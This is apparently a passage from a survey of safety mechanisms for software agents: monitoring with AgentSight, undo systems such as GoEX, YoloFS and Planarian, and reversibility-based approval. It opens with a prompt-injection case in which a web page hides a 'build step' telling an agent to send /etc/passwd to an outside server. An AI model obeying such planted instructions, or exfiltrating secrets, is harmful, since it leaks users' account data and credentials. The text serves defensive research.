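In one case study, a user asked an agent to build a C project. A web page contained hidden instructions, disguised as a build step, to send `/etc/passwd`, a list of the machine's accounts, to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model flagged sending the file as inconsistent with the goal of building the project.

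This is a good demonstration, but Zheng and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rate. They measured the added running time more carefully, finding 0.4% for compiling a project, 3.4% for analysing one and 4.9% for writing code, an average of 2.9%. The figure for each task comes from only three runs with AgentSight and three without.

The verdict is also only advisory. The second model analyses the record while the agent keeps working, so the file may already have left the machine when the warning appears. The warning can still prompt the user to stop the agent, replace stolen passwords and undo other changes.

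### GoEX and the idea of acting first

If no check stops a harmful command, its effects can only be undone afterwards or limited by measures already in place. Recovery often fails today. Among Zhong and colleagues' cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, with users losing all the affected data in 23% of cases and some of it in 17%.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early case for building undo into agent software. They argued that people can judge a result more easily than the code that will produce it, so a system could act first and let the user reverse the action. GoEX does this in several ways:

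- **Online services:** a developer or a language model supplies a reverse call, such as deleting a message that the agent has just posted. GoEX records whether the reverse call worked.
- **Databases:** GoEX either runs a reverse operation or leaves the transaction open until the user accepts or cancels it. An open transaction guarantees a clean reversal but can make other users wait.
- **Files:** GoEX runs a reverse command or restores an earlier version from Git.

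A reverse operation written by a model may be wrong, so GoEX can test it for databases and files. It runs the action and its reversal on a copy inside a container and checks that this restores the starting state. For a database, the model writes a miniature version to test on, because copying the real one would take too many resources. A reversal that works on the miniature could still fail on the full database.

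For actions that can't be reliably reversed, the researchers proposed "damage confinement". For example, if the user asks GoEX to send a Slack message, it provides the credentials for Slack but not for the user's bank. GoEX chose credentials by searching the request for service names, so a passing mention of the bank could have been enough for it to provide the bank credentials too.

### Snapshots and their scope

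Newer systems save earlier states automatically, so nobody has to write a reverse command for each action. YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command by default, and the agent can return to any snapshot. In tests with a large file, its read and write speeds were within about 2% of the underlying file system's. Git is a weaker substitute because an agent can delete the folder that holds Git's history.

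YoloFS keeps changes separate until the user accepts them, so other programs can't use the new files before then. *NaSh* (2025) instead proposes writing changes to the real files immediately and saving the old versions. Other programs can then use the new files, but they may act on a harmful change before anyone reverses it.

*EvoUndo* (2026) tested whether recovery methods could reverse one change while keeping a valid later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 cases because it also erased the later change. Saving only what the first change affected worked much better, provided the system knew exactly what that was. A file trace can supply this information.

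Local snapshots also don't cover remote services. If an agent updates a customer database and writes a report on the changes, restoring only the local files removes the report but leaves the database altered. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines snapshots of local files and running programs with a record of how to reverse each supported remote change. For databases, it saves the original rows in the same transaction that modifies them.

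After a rollback, Planarian also tells the agent which state it has restored. Otherwise the conversation would still describe changes that no longer exist, and the agent might rely on them. State management added 1–3% to completion times on system and database administration tasks.

### Effects that cannot be undone

Some effects can't be fully reversed. A company can delete a message but can't make the recipient forget its contents, and replacing a leaked password doesn't undo what a thief did with the old one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that few systems could roll back their own decisions and even fewer could reverse outside effects.

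A harness can sort actions by reversibility before they run. *Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes categories ranging from actions that change nothing to those that can't practically be undone. Commands that change only local files could then run first and be reviewed afterwards, while a payment would need approval in advance. *Parallax* (2026) saves earlier states for recovery and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the system's control.

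Reading a secret should be treated as an irreversible action, even though it changes no files. YoloFS therefore asks the user before any command reads a protected path. Suppose the agent runs `cargo build`, and a malicious package in the project tries to read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other machines. YoloFS's prompt would name the key, while an ordinary approval prompt would show only the harmless-looking build command.

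Asking about paths instead of commands can also reduce the number of prompts. In a test by Zhong and colleagues on 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.4 prompts per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and its success rate was almost the same.

For email, Patil and colleagues suggest giving the agent permission to read messages but not to send them. The agent could still draft a reply, and the user would check the text and the recipient before sending it.
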